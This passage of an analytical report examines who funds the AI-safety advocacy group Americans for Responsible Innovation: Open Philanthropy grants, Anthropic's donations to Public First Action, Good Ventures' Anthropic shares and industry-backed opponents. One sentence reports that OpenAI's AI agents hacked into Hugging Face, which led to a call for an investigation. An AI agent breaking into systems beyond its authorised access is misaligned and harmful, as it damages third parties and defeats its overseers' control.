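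Politico made the broader case the same autumn in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to research centres that advise Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

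This criticism was general, but it is the most serious version of the charge because it can apply even if the donor gives no orders. If one funder supports the fellow in a senator's office, the expert who testifies and the group that lobbies, the senator may hear one view from three sources that look independent.

As far as anyone has shown, ARI was not yet financially part of that network. Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was funding ARI entirely himself. The description has fit much better since 2024, when Open Philanthropy became ARI's largest known donor.

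By late 2025 the attacks were coming from the White House, where David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, complained about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). Senior Pentagon officials joined in during September 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one of them, Emil Michael, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous". According to the same article, opponents of regulation use such rhetoric to discredit wider public anxiety about AI.

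The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It claims that a network of effective altruist donors and people around Anthropic has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. In a press release, the group describes the spending as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". But its own figure for political giving is $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, and Open Philanthropy's two grants to ARI and CRI are about 0.1 per cent of the $5.9 billion. The group also claims that 99.8 per cent of the political giving went to one side, but ARI's own PAC split its reported contributions in May and June 2026 almost evenly between the parties.

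### ARI's priorities and its claim of independence

Americans for Responsible Innovation states on its website that it is "run fully independently of our donors". Such assurances are common. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research.

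ARI's stated priorities include current harms and national security. Its ten principles include maintaining America's lead, training government staff, countering concentration and adopting AI in government responsibly. Raji's complaint that safety money crowds out present-day problems does not fit these priorities well.

A list of principles is easy to publish, however, so ARI's campaigns are better evidence. An article on its site, MacKenzie's *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, promotes a letter from startup founders. The letter supports the federal AI Safety Institute, which an effective altruist funder would probably like, but also a programme of shared resources for AI researchers and a bigger role for small technology companies. According to ARI's press page, Carson helped lead a letter in August 2026 asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI after its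 AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The hack is close to the kind of danger Open Philanthropy has long worried about.

ARI published its first proposals in March 2024, before any known grant from Open Philanthropy, so the overlap does not show that the donor chose the agenda. More likely, the donor looked for a group that already agreed with it and helped it grow. ARI's assurance of independence does not rule this out, because a group can make every decision freely and still be as large as it is only because one donor likes its views.

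Concentrated funding also creates dependence. Open Philanthropy probably provided more than half of the two groups' 2024 contributions. It had little say over how ARI spent a general support grant, but ARI would still have had a reason to avoid offending a donor whose grant it needed renewed. A case in which ARI publicly opposed something its main donor wanted would be better evidence of independence. ARI does not offer one on the page where it claims to be independent.

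Donors with ties to effective altruism also want different policies. Fortune notes that some effective altruist organisations advocate heavy regulation or even pauses in AI development, while Open Philanthropy took a more technical approach and funded alignment research. The fact that a group receives "effective altruist money" therefore doesn't show which laws it supports.

### The charge that the money serves Anthropic

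In 2023, critics said that safety rules could protect both OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Politico pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Since then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has become a major funder of the campaign against strict AI rules, and critics now concentrate on Anthropic. In an AFP report carried by Digital Journal, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", regulatory capture being when a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

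The policy argument behind this charge is plausible. Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden companies such as Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Either could be right, depending on the rule. Requiring every developer to get a licence would hurt startups most, while an audit that applies only above a high spending threshold would not affect them.

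Anthropic does want more regulation. When it announced a donation in July 2026, it called for independent evaluation of advanced models, civil penalties, and government power to block dangerous releases (Anthropic, 2026). ARI has supported audits since its launch, so the two agree on at least part of the agenda. They might agree because of money or because they share a view of the risks, and it is impossible to tell which from their agreement alone.

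ARI's call for an investigation of OpenAI is similarly ambiguous evidence of donor influence. A critic could note that OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, but the incident was serious enough that a safety group with different donors might also have called for an investigation.

### Good Ventures' Anthropic shares

ARI's clearest financial connection to Anthropic is through its largest donor, Moskovitz. He took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, according to Politico. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, says that Moskovitz put the shares into Good Ventures, where their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass says they now make up most of the foundation's portfolio. These figures come from Bass's own audit, which Bass announced in a social media post.

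Bass's post criticizes the AI evaluator METR and does not name ARI, but the same reasoning could apply to ARI. If Anthropic prospers, Good Ventures has more to give away and the groups it supports can expect larger grants, but they may lose their funding if Anthropic fails. A grantee might therefore go easy on the company without anyone asking it to. Stan (2026) also ties Coefficient Giving's future grantmaking to two stock market listings in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

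Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from the investment would go "back into our philanthropic work". This is a good answer to the suspicion that he funds safety groups to get richer, but not to Bass's argument that the grantees themselves benefit when the shares rise.

The timing of the known grants weakens the argument. Open Philanthropy made its grants to ARI and CRI in 2024, before the rise that Bass describes. ARI's money also came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is separate from the foundation that Bass says holds the shares. CRI's grant may have come from that foundation, Good Ventures, but there is no public evidence that it sold Anthropic shares to pay for the grant. The incentive would matter more for a renewal in 2026 or later, but no such grant is on record yet.

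### Public First and its gifts from Anthropic

Anthropic has given much larger sums to Public First Action, another organisation that Carson helps lead. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded it in November 2025. Like ARI, it is a 501(c)(4). It has ties to three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. One supports Republicans, one supports Democrats, and the third, Public First, is bipartisan.

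Anthropic announced its first gift in *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), and the July statement announced the next. The information on the personal gifts below comes from election filings covered in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |
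| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First super PAC | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | More than $2 million | By June 2026 |

None of these payments went to ARI. They total more than $43 million, about eight times ARI's 2024 income, so a critic who treats Public First and ARI as one organisation greatly overstates ARI's known funding from Anthropic.

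Even Public First may not get most of its money from Anthropic. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, describes it as "primarily funded by Anthropic". But according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by the end of June, a quarter of the total. Including Anthropic's July gift of $20 million, its share is $40 million out of at least $100 million, or at most 40 per cent. Both shares rely on Public First's own fundraising claim, which no filing yet confirms.

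Anthropic also barred Public First from spending the company's first gift on federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed. Many news outlets had assumed the opposite, and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The July gift carries a similar restriction.

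The restriction has less effect than it might seem. Public First could use Anthropic's money for public education and save other donors' money for elections. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. One Public First advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urged voters to call him.

The most pointed criticism of Carson's network concerns its donors other than Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Since Anthropic's money could not be used for this, the $5.5 million must have come from people or groups whose names are not public. Transformer called this ironic for an organisation that demands transparency from AI companies. Public First Action said its general policy is not to comment on its donors.

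No public record shows Public First Action giving money to ARI, but that is weak evidence that it has not. ARI's latest available tax return covers 2024, before Public First existed. Public First's 2026 return would have to list any large grants, but it will not be due until 2027 if the group uses the calendar year.

The documented link between the two groups is Carson, who is president of ARI and a leader of Public First. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if ARI receives no money from it. A critic can fairly call this a potential conflict of interest. None of these critics gives an example of ARI softening or dropping a position that Anthropic disliked, which would be evidence of an actual conflict.

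### ARI's ban on corporate money

ARI's strongest reply to the charge about Anthropic is its rule that it does "not take money from for-profit corporations or non-U.S. entities", which it presents as a way to protect its independence. The rule bars direct gifts from Anthropic, and none is on record. It also bars gifts from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

As worded, the rule still allows some indirect funding from AI companies. Their employees and shareholders may give, and so may nonprofits, even those that get their own money from corporations. The rule would therefore allow a grant from Public First Action. Nothing suggests that ARI has accepted money through such a nonprofit, but a ban on money that originated with AI companies would be a stronger safeguard.

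The rule is also hard for outsiders to check, because ARI's list of supporters may be incomplete and gives no amounts or dates. The list includes both Coefficient Giving and Omidyar Network, for example, but one could have given far more than the other. This matters for the charge that a few donors dominate, because a list of eight names can make the funding look more evenly spread than it is.

Carson and Gastfriend seem to have said little in public that directly answers the charges about ARI's reliance on Open Philanthropy and Carson's two roles. Gastfriend's remark about paying for ARI himself is from 2023, before the Open Philanthropy grants. Carson's better-known comments on money are about Public First. When that group announced its $80 million, Carson said every dollar was a signal to politicians that they would not "stand alone" if they backed AI safeguards, according to Axios.

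### How industry-funded opponents compare

ARI's defenders can point out that many of its opponents also have wealthy backers. The main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Its donors include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Washington Examiner reported that it had raised $75 million by the end of June 2026 and still had $31 million. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy ads.

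| | Legal form | What the public can learn about its donors |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 501(c)(4) | Eight names on its website, no amounts |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Anthropic's gifts, which Anthropic announced |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Its link to Leading the Future, but no donor list |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Names and amounts in election filings |

Build American AI is the closest comparison to ARI because both are advocacy groups that can keep their donors private, but ARI discloses more. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, did not provide a list of donors when Transformer asked for one for its article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. He instead attacked Transformer for its funding from Open Philanthropy and related groups. That funding is relevant, but Transformer publishes its donors and has also harshly criticised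 Public First.

Leamer's other comments have made the industry's funding less clear. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Leamer said that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project and that the "corporate funders all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither the group nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI.

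Public First Action and Leading the Future have both paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future has named its donors, but Public First has passed along millions of dollars from donors it will not name.

The industry's financial advantage over safety groups and their donors has also shrunk. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million for the election cycle, and reported that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. The super PAC then reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

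Several writers argue that both sides deserve the same scrutiny. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the New York Post for quoting Leamer on the wealth of AI "doomers" without mentioning who funds Build American AI. It also notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group with close ties to Trump's circle. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic as part of the industry. It counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies and their leaders, and argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters whichever company it comes from.

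Build American AI's secrecy is a good reason to distrust a critic who demands disclosure only from ARI, but it does not answer the criticism, which is about how much ARI depends on Coefficient Giving. ARI could settle much of that question by publishing the amount and date of each large gift.
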